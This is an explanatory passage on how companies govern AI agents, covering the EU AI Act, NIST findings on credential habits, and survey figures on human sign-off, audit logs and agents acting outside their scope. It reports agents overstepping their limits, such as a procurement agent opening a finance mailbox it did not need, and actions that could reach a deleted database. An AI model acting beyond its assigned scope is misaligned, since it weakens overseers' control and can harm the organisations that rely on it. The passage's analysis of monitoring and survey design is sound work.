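The AI Act's duties depend on what an agent is used for. An agent that screens job applicants could count as high-risk, while one that processes invoices normally would not. A company using the invoice agent might still face the access-review rules described earlier if it is publicly traded or handles payment cards.

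Voluntary guidance can also gain force indirectly, for example if a customer writes the agencies' recommendations into a contract or an insurer asks whether a company follows them.

### What companies say they do

*Back to the Future* describes habits that fall well short of the agencies' advice. According to NIST, people commonly share their own login details with agents. Companies use long-lived keys because these are often the fastest way to get an agent working, and the keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many agents run under a user's account on that user's computer. NIST doesn't estimate how many companies do these things, but the measurement study of live MCP servers suggests that at least the long-lived keys are widespread.

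In September 2026, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates reported that 65% of survey respondents had seen agents act outside their scope. In October, the news site Help Net Security reported on a survey in which 70% of respondents let agents act without human sign-off and 49% could audit every action.

The agencies advise prior approval only for high-impact actions. A company would count toward the 70% whether it lets an agent sort mail or send $1 million without approval, so the figure doesn't show that these companies ignore the official advice.

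The 49% figure is easier to compare with the guidance, because the agencies recommend comprehensive logs of what agents do. About half of the respondents couldn't meet that standard, even by their own account. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least

70% + 51% − 100% = 21%

let agents act without sign-off and couldn't audit everything the agents did. These companies have the weakest protection, since nobody checks some actions beforehand and nobody can fully check them afterward. The true share could be as high as 51%, depending on how the answers overlap.

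The 65% figure is the hardest to interpret because respondents decide for themselves what "scope" means. When the procurement agent opened the finance team's shared mailbox, it had permission, but its work didn't require that access. A security manager might call that out of scope, while an engineer who checks only permissions would not. The figure can also cover anything from an unnecessary search to a deleted database.

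A share of companies also says little about how often agents misbehave. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of acting out of scope at least once in a year, independently of the others. A company with n agents then has a

1 − 0.99^n

chance of seeing it happen. For a company with 10 agents, that is about 10%. For one with 105 agents, it is about 65%. The survey's result could therefore reflect frequent misbehavior by a few agents or rare misbehavior by many.

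Better monitoring can also make a company look worse, because a company that logs every action will notice more out-of-scope behavior than one that logs almost nothing. A higher reported percentage next year might therefore mean that agents have become less reliable or that companies have started monitoring them more closely.

Companies that sell security products often sponsor surveys like these, and a sponsor can influence which questions respondents see and which answers get publicized. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor that sells a monitoring product has little reason to ask how many of the out-of-scope actions caused harm.

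A more informative survey would give every respondent the same definition, such as "an action that the agent's written purpose did not require". Each company would then count the actions that fit this definition in 100 recent tasks, drawn at random from its logs, and report how many caused harm. This would be a better test of whether companies can audit their agents than asking them, because those whose logs were too poor for the exercise would have to say so.
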